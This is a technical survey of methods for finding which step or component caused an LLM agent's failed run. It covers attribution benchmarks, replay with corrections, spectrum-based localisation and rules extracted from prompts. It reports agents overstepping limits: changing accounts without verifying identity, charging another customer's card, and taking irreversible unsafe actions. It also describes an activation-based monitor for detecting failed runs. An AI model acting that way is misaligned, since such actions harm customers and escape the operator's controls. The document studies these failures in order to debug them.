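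The finding that only 66 of 596 failures had a confirmed faulty step shouldn't be generalized to all agents. It comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and the share of failures with a confirmed step was 36% on airline tasks but 2% on retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on tau2-bench, the share was 63% in retail and 87% in telecommunications. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that every benchmark should publish this share, and that researchers should report how much a method outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position. Such rules find only 12% to 16% of the labelled steps on Who&When, so position can't account for the best results on that benchmark.

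SILENT-Bench also tests whether a monitor can detect failed runs. The monitor compares the agent's internal activations with those from known successful runs and treats a large difference as a possible sign of failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Transcript length alone reached 0.64, and a Mistral model acting as a judge reached 0.43. On a harder set of runs in which no tool reported an error, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.62. If 5% of runs failed, only about a quarter of the alerts from a combined version that flagged a tenth of successful runs would be real failures. The monitor needs no examples of failure, but someone must still establish which earlier runs succeeded.

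### Errors that researchers put there

Researchers can avoid guessing where an error began by causing it themselves. *Who&When Pro* inserts each error into a replay of a successful run. Because the original run succeeded, the steps before the inserted error are unlikely to contain a fatal mistake. This is much stronger evidence of where an error began than a vote among annotators.

This method identifies where an error entered, but it doesn't settle who should have caught it. If someone planted the invented year in the museum run, the researcher would be the labeled source of the error whether or not the verifier was supposed to check facts.

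The planted errors may also be recognisable by their wording rather than by what makes them wrong. Xu and Gao's October audit showed this with a classifier that was given each step on its own. In one run of a text-based game, an agent says a book is ready to be put away before it has found the book. A person would recognise the error by comparing the claim with an earlier step, which records that the book isn't there. The classifier relied most on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", and it still found 273 of 285 errors after another model had reworded them.

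These clues come partly from the way the benchmark creates errors. It adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then lets the agent continue. In the game, the agent continues without written reasoning, so trained models learned to use the point where the reasoning stops as a clue.

Models without such training don't seem to use that shortcut. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56–59% of the errors in the game. Xu and Gao then added a generic sentence to each empty step after the error, which moved the end of the reasoning to the end of the run. Only one of the models' 536 correct answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one. Deleting all the reasoning lowered each model's score by more than 40 percentage points. The models were evidently using what the agent had written, so their scores remain useful even though a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't prove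 that a method can debug an agent.

Natural failures seem to have fewer clues of this kind. Xu and Gao compared two classifiers on 468 failures from AFTraj, the benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors. One used the words of each step, and the other used only features such as the step's position, length and format. The classifier that used the words was correct 64% of the time on planted errors, compared with 45% for the other, but on natural errors it did no better, at 58% compared with 63%.

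## Can re-running and altering the system locate faults without a specification?

The attribution methods described so far mostly look for faults by reading a trace. A developer can also change one thing, run the system again and see whether it succeeds. If a correction at step 9 turns failure into success, the developer seems to have found the fault without a contract for any component. Even Stoica and colleagues recommend a version of this. They think debugging black-box components in isolation may be infeasible, so they suggest altering the whole system and measuring how its performance changes.

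### Replaying a run with one correction

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, describe a debugger that tests each diagnosis by replay, which means running a recorded trace again from a chosen step, usually with one thing changed. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into trials. Each trial starts when the system makes a plan and ends when it makes a new one.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspect step and gives a reason.
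3. The model writes a correction, which may change the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent.
4. The system returns to its saved state just before the suspect step, applies the correction and continues. This happens three times, because results vary.

The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction but make little or no progress. In one case, the model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file of train data, although the agent had already opened it. The agent followed the corrected instructions to open the file, but the run still failed. Someone who had only read the trace might still have believed the diagnosis.

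| Tasks | Trials corrected | Runs that succeeded | Diagnoses validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

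GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the corrections, so newer models might do better at both. In most of the inconclusive trials, the agents didn't carry out the correction. One correction required the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

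DoVer's developers built it partly because they distrusted the labels in Who&When. They re-read 29 Who&When runs and judged the label uncertain in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine runs, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, the blame lay between two agents, as when an orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist and the agent clicked an unrelated one. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error. GPT-5 matched 53% of the certain labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The groups are small, but the gap suggests that some of the "wrong" answers on Who&When reflect doubtful labels.

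### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each correction with a placebo, which restores the state before the chosen step, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. The score is the success rate after the correction minus the rate after the placebo, with five runs of each.

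Changing a single well-chosen action can apparently rescue many failed runs. In one test, 13 recent models were given 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where small models had handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each of the 13 models read the whole trace of a run and could replace one action. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest was 32.3, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

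The effect of a placebo also depends on the step where the run resumes. When Canale and Soulis resumed runs from a random step with no correction, 27.7% succeeded, compared with only about 4.5% at the steps Grok chose. Presumably, a run that resumes before the mistake has another chance to avoid it, while a run that resumes at the mistaken step repeats it.

If 27.7% of unaided runs succeeded, at least two out of three would succeed about 19% of the time, so DoVer would validate about 19% of useless corrections. But Canale and Soulis cite another dataset in which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures, and at that rate DoVer would validate about 1% of them. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise and revise the final answer, and neither method rescued any of 26 failed GAIA cases. That comparison doesn't measure how often a run would recover if it resumed from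 the same step without the correction.

The rule in *CausalFlow* (2026) is easier to satisfy by luck, because it calls a step causally responsible if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. If useless replacements succeed 10% of the time, five attempts will produce at least one success 41% of the time.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A developer who doesn't know which step to suspect can run the same task many times and look for actions that occur mainly in failed runs. Software engineers call this spectrum-based fault localisation. In ordinary programs, it compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests.

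Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted it to agents in a method called FAMAS. It runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model then turns each trace into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. Finally, a formula ranks the entries by suspicion. The basic version, called Kulczynski2, averages two fractions:

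score = ½ × (failed runs with the action ÷ all failed runs + failed runs with the action ÷ all runs with the action)

FAMAS adjusts this score for how active each agent is and how often an action repeats. Ge and colleagues give the example of a system that had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. It searched the web with a poor description, got the wrong results, made a new plan and searched badly again. Suppose six runs of that task fail and four succeed, with these counts:

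| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a first plan | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Searches with a poor description | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.92 |
| Makes a second plan | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |

The formula correctly ranks the poor search above the first plan, which occurs in every run. But it ranks the second plan highest, even though replanning is a response to the trouble, not its cause. The counts show only which actions accompany failure, so a developer would have to alter an action to find out whether it affects the outcome.

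On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of runs and the right action in 29.4%. It did best on the long traces, where it identified the right action in 41.4% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 later had a similar success rate, finding 39.3% of the faulty steps by reading a sample of those traces. Scoring by action is somewhat easier than scoring by step, because a repeated action, such as the same poor search at steps 3 and 21, can count as one. The FAMAS result is still strong for a method that used a much older model and no contracts.

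FAMAS is also slow, taking about 38 minutes per short trace and over four hours per long one. It needs some successful runs, too, because if every run fails, the second fraction in the formula is 1 for every action and the most common actions rank first.

For the bachelor's thesis *Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?*, Schouwenaars (2026) collected 81 to 165 runs for each of three programming tasks to get enough successes and failures. The best variant, which also recorded when an action occurred, found 27.8% of the faulty actions with its first guess. The maximum was 31.9%, because most tasks had several faulty actions. Schouwenaars chose the best settings on the same three tasks, and a language model supplied the labels, so the method may do worse elsewhere.

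### How many runs does a component swap need?

Stoica and colleagues propose swapping a component for an equivalent one, such as a different model or document store, and comparing the system's performance with each. They call this statistical debugging, but don't estimate how many runs it takes.

Suppose a system succeeds 60% of the time and a new component would raise that to 70%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is:

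*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 runs of each version. Detecting a rise to 80% would take only about 79 runs of each, but detecting a rise to 65% would take nearly 1,500. With just 20 runs of each, the better component would score no higher than the old one about three times in ten.

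The failed chat task in the first section took 22 minutes. At that speed, 706 consecutive runs would take almost 11 days. A developer with five suspect components would need more runs, because each of the five tests could give a false alarm. Lowering the false-alarm risk to 1% per test raises the requirement to about 526 runs of each version, or roughly 3,150 in total for the original system and five altered ones. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed, but a developer investigating one unusual failure may have only one relevant task.

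A clear improvement still doesn't identify the faulty component. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, distinguish whether a swap helped from why it helped. In one study they discuss, an agent completed more tasks when a monitor warned it of trouble and gave it information for recovering. But moving the same number of warnings to other points made no detectable difference, so the gain seems to have come from the recovery information rather than the timing of the warnings. Only 14 of the 33 comparisons of completed tasks that Zhang and Chang examined reported the uncertainty of the difference.

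Calling a replacement component "equivalent" also implicitly assumes part of a specification. A developer who replaces a fare finder that includes taxes with one that doesn't has changed what the component does, but can recognise the change only by knowing what the component was supposed to do.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Replay requires a developer to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its memory. Canale and Soulis could do this because their retailer was a simulation. Before each correction, their program repeated every earlier action and checked that it produced exactly the same result. With real services, a developer can't buy 353 plane tickets to test a booking component or retract an email after each attempt.

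Stoica and colleagues suggest saving the system's state before each operation, recording how to undo it, or working in an isolated copy. For many programming tasks, copying the files is enough. Simulating an airline is harder, because a corrected agent may make requests that never occurred in the original run, and someone has to decide how the simulated airline responds to them.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, measured what happens when a repair comes too late. They ran 96 simulated workflows, such as refunds and data publication, and planted one bad decision in each of 72. In the refund task, for example, the agent might update the wrong order, which left a permanent record. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended with the correct result and 50% avoided unsafe operations. When the agent could repair its work after learning that the run had failed, 99% of runs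 ended with the correct result, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%. Interrupting the agent when a monitor detected a problem raised that share to 87.5%.

Intervening during a run can be harder than explaining the failure afterwards. Canale and Soulis also let models watch runs in progress and replace one action before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 30.6 points this way, and by 45.2 points when it could study the whole failed run. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

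### Does finding the fault help to repair it?

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues added a localiser that identified the exact faulty step in all 72 faulty runs. When the agent received this information, the share of runs that were both correct and safe rose from 85.4% to 87.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.50).

That result is weak evidence that localisation is useless, because the test left almost no room for improvement. Only 14 runs were still failing before Wang and colleagues added the localiser, and in 12 of them the agent had already done something irreversible. The agent repaired the other two. It also needed 1.24 fewer steps per run on average.

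Results from program repair research are more mixed. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) tested six localisation methods with three repair models. The share of bugs repaired at the first attempt fell in 17 of the 18 combinations. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points, though few were distinguishable from chance. A wrong location could mislead a repair model, but even the right one often isn't enough. In *Beyond Localization* (2026), three repair systems improved when given perfect locations but still repaired fewer than half of the bugs. *BLAgent* (2026) reports that finding the right file makes a repair substantially more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

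Sometimes a failed attempt contains little correct work to keep before the error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed attempts at problems that required written calculations. Retrying with a diagnosis fixed 18.5%, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry. At most about 16% of the failures had any correct work before an identifiable first error, so most repairs meant starting again.

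Where a correction is made seems to matter more in the long runs that Canale and Soulis studied. Corrections at the step that other models most often chose raised success by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points at other steps. But GPT-6 Astra, which chose this step most often, ranked only eighth for repairs, so a model can agree with the others about where a run went wrong and still propose a less effective action.

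### What a successful change leaves open

These experiments don't need contracts for individual components, but they still need a test of the whole run. DoVer relies on benchmarks with known answers, and FAMAS requires its re-runs to be sorted into successes and failures. Canale and Soulis's checker compares refunds to the cent and verifies the required emails. Outside a benchmark, a developer has to supply the test.

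*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) shows how much a weak standard can limit the search for faults. Of 488 faulty programs, 212 passed every test available to the repair system and failed only hidden ones. A system that waited for a visible failure would not have looked for those bugs. The available tests supported localisation for only 44 of the 488 programs. A bad repair can also pass a weak test, such as a replay of the chat task in which the agent gets the repository but still uses its colleague's name.

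Even with a good test, several different changes may fix the same failure. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the only violation was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none for the placebo. Canale and Soulis therefore credit a model for a change that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

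Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, search for all the smallest sets of changes that rescue a run. This shows whether two corrections are both necessary or either is enough, cases that look similar in a trace. For example, when an agent books the wrong day and also leaves out taxes, both corrections are necessary, and testing them one at a time would miss the repair. The method found every such set in a pilot of 24 arithmetic tasks, but the researchers had planted the errors and supplied the correct messages. The search can also grow quickly. Testing every single change and every pair among 100 steps, with three runs each, would take about 15,000 runs.

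For the $640 plane ticket, a complete search would find two possible fixes, one in the fare finder and one in the booking component, and the developer would still have to choose between them. If another product uses the same finder and expects fares without taxes, changing the finder would break that product, and replaying the ticket purchase would not reveal the problem.

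## Can the missing rules be recovered from prompts, tools and past runs?

A developer deciding whether the fare finder or the booking component is at fault may not need to write a contract from scratch. If the finder's prices exclude taxes according to its tool description, the finder worked correctly and the fault is in the booking component. Developers seldom collect such statements in one document, but they leave them in system prompts, tool schemas and company policies. Records of past runs also show how a system usually behaves. Several tools from 2026 use language models to turn this material into a partial specification, then compare a run with it. Researchers call this approach specification-based fault localisation.

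### Extracting rules from a system prompt

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that takes an agent's system prompt, its tool schemas and the messages from one run. A language model reads the prompt and schemas and writes four lists of rules:

- Output rules cover what the agent tells the user. One airline rule forbids subjective comments.
- Transition rules cover the order and combination of actions. For example, the airline agent must not write to the customer and call a tool in the same message.
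- Forbidden edges are pairs of tool calls that must never follow one another.
- Argument rules cover the values that each tool accepts.

The model may include only rules that the text states explicitly, and if it finds none of a given kind, it leaves that list empty. It also predicts a plan and a final state from the user's request. LLM judges then score the run from 0 to 100 on each list and each prediction. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on the items AgentPex treats as critical, which always include the output rules and the predicted plan.

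In the main example, an airline customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects she booked some by mistake. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finds the clashes and cancels the two reservations she chooses. The benchmark, tau2-bench, gives this run a perfect score because the database ends in the right state. AgentPex checks the run against 68 output rules and 36 transition rules and finds several violations. The agent made four subjective or overly polite remarks, such as telling Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Four times, it wrote to her and called a tool in the same message. It also never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

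AgentPex gives the run 85 out of 100, and the four remarks alone are enough to cap the score at 85. Sophia probably wouldn't mind the remarks. The missing confirmation could matter more, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. But the confirmation step comes from the plan the model predicted, and none of the airline rules that Sharma and colleagues quote requires it.

The wider results also mix trivial and serious violations. Sharma and colleagues tested 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, three models that newer ones have since surpassed. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. However, 449 of the 723 violations recorded for Claude were for combining a message with a tool call, which seldom affects the customer. A few violations were much more worrying. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without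 verifying the customer's identity, which a check of the final database could easily miss.

Broken rules are a poor guide to whether a run failed. Sharma and colleagues used the score for output rules to separate failed runs from successful ones and got an AUROC of 0.680. Flagging every run that scored below 65 would catch 48% of the failures. Whether an agent follows a rule about tone, for example, doesn't determine whether it cancels the right flights. Some database errors also leave no sign in the conversation.

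The extracted rules seem mostly accurate, though the evidence is thin. In a manual check of telecommunications runs, all 13 violations examined were real, but with so few checked, a false-alarm rate as high as one in five is still plausible. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt fully, and the tenth omitted a condition. Nine of ten passages from the prompt appeared in the extracted rules.

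### Adding rules as the run unfolds

AgentPex mainly checks whether an agent followed its instructions. AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues released in February 2026 with their benchmark of failed runs, uses recovered rules to find the step that caused a failure. It creates global constraints once from the tool schemas and any written policy, then creates dynamic constraints at each step from the task and the run so far.

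Each constraint has a guard, which determines when the constraint applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. If the guard is false at a step, AgentRx skips the constraint. Otherwise it records whether the step satisfies or violates the assertion, along with the evidence. These outcomes closely match the IDLE, ACTIVE and FAIL values that Graebener and colleagues use for contracts.

One constraint comes from a run in which a shopping agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available:

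- Guard: step 7 is a message from the assistant that mentions T-shirts.
- Assertion: the number of available options in the message equals the number of variants marked as available in the latest product lookup.

A short program counts the variants in the tool's reply and compares the total with the agent's number. The two numbers differ, so AgentRx records a violation at step 7. The store's policy doesn't need a rule about counting T-shirts, because the expected number comes from the tool's output. AgentRx can therefore sometimes supply a standard for an intermediate step when no developer has written one.

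Other constraints need a language model to check them. For example, before an agent cancels or changes an order, it must describe the action and identify the order, and the customer must explicitly agree. The checker passes the step if the evidence is unclear, which reduces false alarms but may let some real violations through.

AgentRx logs the violations and gives the log to an LLM judge along with the full trace. The judge looks for the first failure that the agent never recovers from, and may ignore any violation that seems irrelevant. It can also use a checklist of yes-or-no questions about nine types of failure, such as whether the agent invented a fact or misread a tool's output.

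### How much does the log of violations help?

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work. Comparing AgentRx with the same judge without the recovered rules better shows how much those rules contribute. The next table gives step accuracy with GPT-5, averaged over three attempts. Flash is a system for diagnosing incidents in cloud services, and the mixed set comes from MAST and Who&When.

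| Source of failed runs | Runs | Plain judge | Judge with violations | Reported for AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Mixed set | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The violations helped most on tau-bench, where the judge found the right step in about five more of the 39 runs. The gain was nearly ten points on the mixed set and less than two on the others. The last column shows the result from the best set-up for each row. For Flash, that set-up used the checklist without any violations, so the recovered rules contributed nothing to the 82.5%.

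The 75% is a relative gain over an adapted version of the method from Who&When. On tau-bench, AgentRx's 42.7% is more than double that method's 18.8%, but the plain judge reached 29.9% without any recovered rules. AgentRx's average relative gain over the plain judge is about 19%. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the tool, reports an absolute improvement of 23.6% over prompting methods, measured on an earlier version of the benchmark with 115 runs.

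The benefit also depends on the model. When Barke and colleagues used o3, the violations alone lowered step accuracy on tau-bench from 29.1% to 27.4%, while the violations and checklist together raised it to 34.2%. On Magentic-One, o3 did slightly better without either.

The tau-bench runs come with a written policy, whereas the Flash and Magentic-One runs don't. Having more written material to extract may not fully explain AgentRx's gain on tau-bench, because the gain was almost as large on the mixed set, which draws on nine different kinds of task. Flash also had little room for improvement, since its runs have a median of only three steps and the plain judge was already right in four-fifths of them.

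In a bachelor's thesis, *Specification-Based Fault Localization for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Aksoy (2026) rebuilt the AgentRx method with GPT-4o and applied it to MAST traces. Fourteen of the traces contained no system prompts, tool schemas or descriptions of the agents' roles. For 13 of these, the program couldn't produce any global constraints, so it had to rely on rules it generated as it read the trace.

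The MAST labels give the type of failure but not the step, so Aksoy measured whether the method named the right type. On 18 other traces with human labels, the method was right in 33.3%, compared with 5.6% for a judge without constraints. However, six of the 18 traces had the same label, so always giving that label would also have scored 33.3%. On the 14 traces without documents, always giving the most common label would have scored 50%, while Aksoy's method averaged 25.7% over ten attempts. The constraints improved a very weak judge, but the thesis doesn't show that they make diagnosis reliable.

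### Rules that apply to any agent

A tool can work without documents if it checks rules that apply to almost every agent. For example, an agent shouldn't repeat the same steps without making progress, whether it books flights or repairs software. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool built around ten such rules. The paper calls them "neural invariants" because a language model usually decides whether each one holds.

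Each invariant corresponds to one type of failure:

| Area | Failures that AgentScope looks for |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Using wrong or invented information; disobeying instructions; lacking necessary information; overlooking available information |
| Control of the run | Continuing after the task is finished; stopping too early; repeating steps |
| Action | Acting against the preceding reasoning; calling a tool incorrectly; a tool call that fails |

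AgentScope first converts the trace into a graph. Each step becomes a node that records the agent's role, the step's purpose, the reasoning, the action and any signs of missing information. Links between nodes show the dependencies between steps. The later checks can then use short, labelled fields, so the model doesn't have to find everything in a long transcript.

AgentScope then runs a separate check for each invariant. Bi and colleagues define a violation of the rule about acting against the preceding reasoning roughly as follows, where *n*ₜ is an action and *n*ₜ₋₁ is the reasoning step before it:

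there is a step *t* such that ¬aligned(purpose of *n*ₜ₋₁, action and tool call of *n*ₜ)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The function "aligned" prompts a language model to judge whether the action fits the stated purpose and advances the task, and whether the tool is suitable. In the chat task from the first section, the agent's purpose was to ask Alex Turner a question, but its action was to rename its own account. A good judge would probably report a mismatch without seeing a rule about the user directory.

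The checks often find several possible failures, and AgentScope keeps them all until the last stage. A model then reads the whole trace and chooses the failure that best explains the bad result, which may not be the earliest one.

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on AgentErrata, a new set of 303 runs. To make AgentErrata, they took successful runs by three agent systems, planted one of the ten types of failure in each and discarded unsuitable results by hand. The table compares AgentScope's step accuracy with the better of two simple methods, all-at-once and step-by-step. None of the methods was given the right answer to the task.

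| Model | AgentErrata: simple / AgentScope | Who&When, short: simple / AgentScope | Who&When, long: simple / AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% / 30.0% | 16.7% / 28.6% | 17.2% / 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3% / 31.4% | 25.4% / 25.4% | 24.1% / 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% / 35.0% | 34.1% / 36.5% | 15.5% / 25.9% |

AgentScope's lead is largest on AgentErrata, which is also the test that suits it best. The planted failures belong to the same ten types that AgentScope's invariants describe, so it had a check for every type. Even with this advantage, it failed to identify the exact step where the error occurred in about two-thirds of the runs. A developer's own system may also fail in ways that the ten types don't cover.

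On Who&When, AgentScope did no better than the simple methods with GPT-5.1, though it still helped the other two models. Bi and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.1 result partly to the labels. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. In one run, the label marks step 4, where a web agent brought back a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. Bi and colleagues consider that a reasonable start and put more weight on steps 11 and 15, where the agent kept clicking on the same page. A content filter eventually ended the run. Their explanation is plausible, but the GPT-5.1 result still isn't evidence that the invariants helped that model.

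Bi and colleagues quote an accuracy range of 25.4% to 77.8% for short Who&When traces, but the higher figure includes answers within three steps of the label, and those traces average only about nine steps. AgentScope named the right type of failure in 43.6% of AgentErrata runs with GPT-4o, compared with 20.6% for a plain judge. However, AgentScope was scored as correct if any of the types on its list was right.

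Checking everything separately takes time. In a sample of 20 traces, checking a four-step run took seven model calls and about 25 seconds, while checking a 120-step run took 242 calls and about 12 minutes. The search for repeated steps was the slowest check because it compares many pairs of segments.

General invariants would help little with the $640 plane ticket. The fare finder was supposed to find a fare, and it called a suitable tool and returned a number in the right format. The booking component compared that number with the limit, as planned. Because the purchase exceeded the user's budget, AgentScope might report that the final result broke an instruction, but it has no invariant specifying which component should add taxes.

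### What past runs can teach

Past runs may contain regularities that nobody documented. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) extract these as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. Their program reduces each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and makes one state for each activity. It then links one state to another if the second activity directly followed the first in a recorded run, and removes most links that occurred only once. A coding agent that searches, edits, searches again and then runs its code would produce links from "search" to "edit", from "edit" to "search", and from "search" to "execute".

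Across 12 datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, few enough for a person to inspect. On tau2-bench, a single machine built from the runs of four language models could reproduce the sequences of all four. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's sequence of actions more than the choice of model does.

However, a run that follows the machine isn't necessarily good. Cho and colleagues measured how much of each new run the machine could reproduce, and found that this didn't predict whether the run had failed (AUROC about 0.50). This is unsurprising, because they built the machine from both failed and successful runs, and nearly every new run fitted it almost perfectly. If an agent habitually left out taxes, that mistake would become part of the pattern, as it would in a test based on a saved run.

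Using only successful runs would remove some bad habits, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining habits are required. Suppose an agent looked up the order before every refund in the log. The lookup might be a company rule or just something the model tends to do, and a thousand more runs with the lookup wouldn't show which. Cho and colleagues cite a mathematical version of this problem, E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, in general, a learner can't identify the rules of a language from correct examples alone, however many there are. The learner also needs examples of what the rules exclude.

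Labels of success and failure supply some of that missing information. When Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled runs, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its moves were, the AUROC rose to 0.80 for a coding agent and 0.94 for telecommunications support. *AutoSpec* (2026) revises an agent's existing safety rules to fit runs labelled safe or unsafe. The revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. (F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Both methods need someone to judge the runs first. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to what the task intended or a specification requires.

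### Wrong rules, symptoms and unwritten expectations

A recovered rule can be wrong even when its source is right. The T-shirt check looks for a number directly before the word "available" and, if it doesn't find one, uses the first number in the message. An agent that correctly wrote "We have 2 colours and 10 shirts in stock" would fail because the program would read the count as 2. One of AgentPex's forbidden edges is also doubtful. It prohibits cancelling a reservation straight after sending a compensation certificate, but the reason given, that a refund must follow verification, doesn't explain the prohibition.

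Even an accurately copied rule may be enforced too strictly. The airline prompt tells the agent to use a calculator tool, but in 11 cases Claude did the arithmetic itself, for example by correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507. Sharma and colleagues point out that prompts rarely distinguish commands that an agent must obey from advice it may ignore, so a program that extracts both will report a departure from either as a violation. It may also count one mistake twice if the same sentence in the prompt appears in two lists of rules.

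Real violations can point to the wrong step. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as though the system had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter, although the block was a consequence of the earlier error. In a Flash run, the agent couldn't connect to a database, but most of the recorded violations concerned whether it had used the right query and the right cluster of servers. These violations steered the judge towards the wrong type of failure. Barke and colleagues added an optional stage that removes constraints likely to cause false alarms, but it wouldn't remove a real violation that was a symptom.

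A language model can sometimes use general knowledge to infer rules that nobody wrote down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a customer named Alice who asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The prompt requires the agent to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the reservation to belong to that user. AgenTest infers that only the owner of a reservation may change it, then creates a simulated customer to test whether the agent enforces this rule.

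AgenTest looks for rules in prompts, tool descriptions and the model's general knowledge. It produced 551 rules for the airline, retail and telecommunications agents in tau2-bench. Agents running on the recent models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash violated 89 and 121 of them, respectively. About 60% of the runs that exposed a violation left no sign of it in the final database state, so an outcome check would have missed the violation.

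These inferred rules are proposals about what a business would want. The program discards a rule if it relies on something absent from the agent's data and instructions, such as a requirement that all passengers be "eligible to travel" when the system has no record of eligibility. This filter can establish that a rule is testable, but someone at the airline would have to decide whether the rule is right. For example, an airline might reasonably let a parent add a bag to a child's reservation, and a test that allows only a reservation's owner to change it would then report correct behaviour as a bug.

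General knowledge doesn't help when the missing information is what one customer wants. In one tau-bench run, the task called for a black lamp, and the shop had several. The benchmark's answer key accepted only one, but the instructions didn't say which. Barke and colleagues classify this as underspecified user intent, the most common root cause in their tau-bench runs, accounting for a third of the failures. When they tested AgentRx's judge separately on each type of failure, it never identified this one, with or without the log of violations. The log did help with other types, such as misread tool outputs, where the judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 100%.

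A log of broken rules is a poor way to find a missing instruction. A developer could add a rule that the agent must ask whenever several products match a request, and a tool like AgentRx could then flag the step where the agent failed to ask. But if a customer asked for a black lamp and several matched, the tool still couldn't determine from the prompt, the product list or a thousand earlier orders which one the customer wanted.

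## What does writing specifications in advance add?

The customer could have specified which black lamp to buy in one more sentence, or the shop's developer could have required the agent to ask. Either step had to come before the agent chose a lamp. Developers can write many kinds of requirements before a run, from the format of a reply to a property that a proof checker must confirm. Stronger requirements rule out more errors but take more work to write.

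### Schemas for outputs

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value in each. Providers can enforce a schema while the model writes, as OpenAI does with its "structured outputs". Without such enforcement, a fare finder might return "about 560 dollars" instead of the required number. The developer would then know at once which component to repair, because the schema covers only the fare finder's output. But a schema can't settle whether the price should include taxes.

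Some conditions on a value concern what the agent does with it later. *ContractBench* (2026) tests two of these: the agent may have to use the value before it expires, or pass it on without changing a character. Suppose an airline's tool returns a price valid for ten minutes and a 40-character code that the agent must supply when it books. A schema can check that the code has 40 characters, but not that they are the right ones or that the price is still valid.

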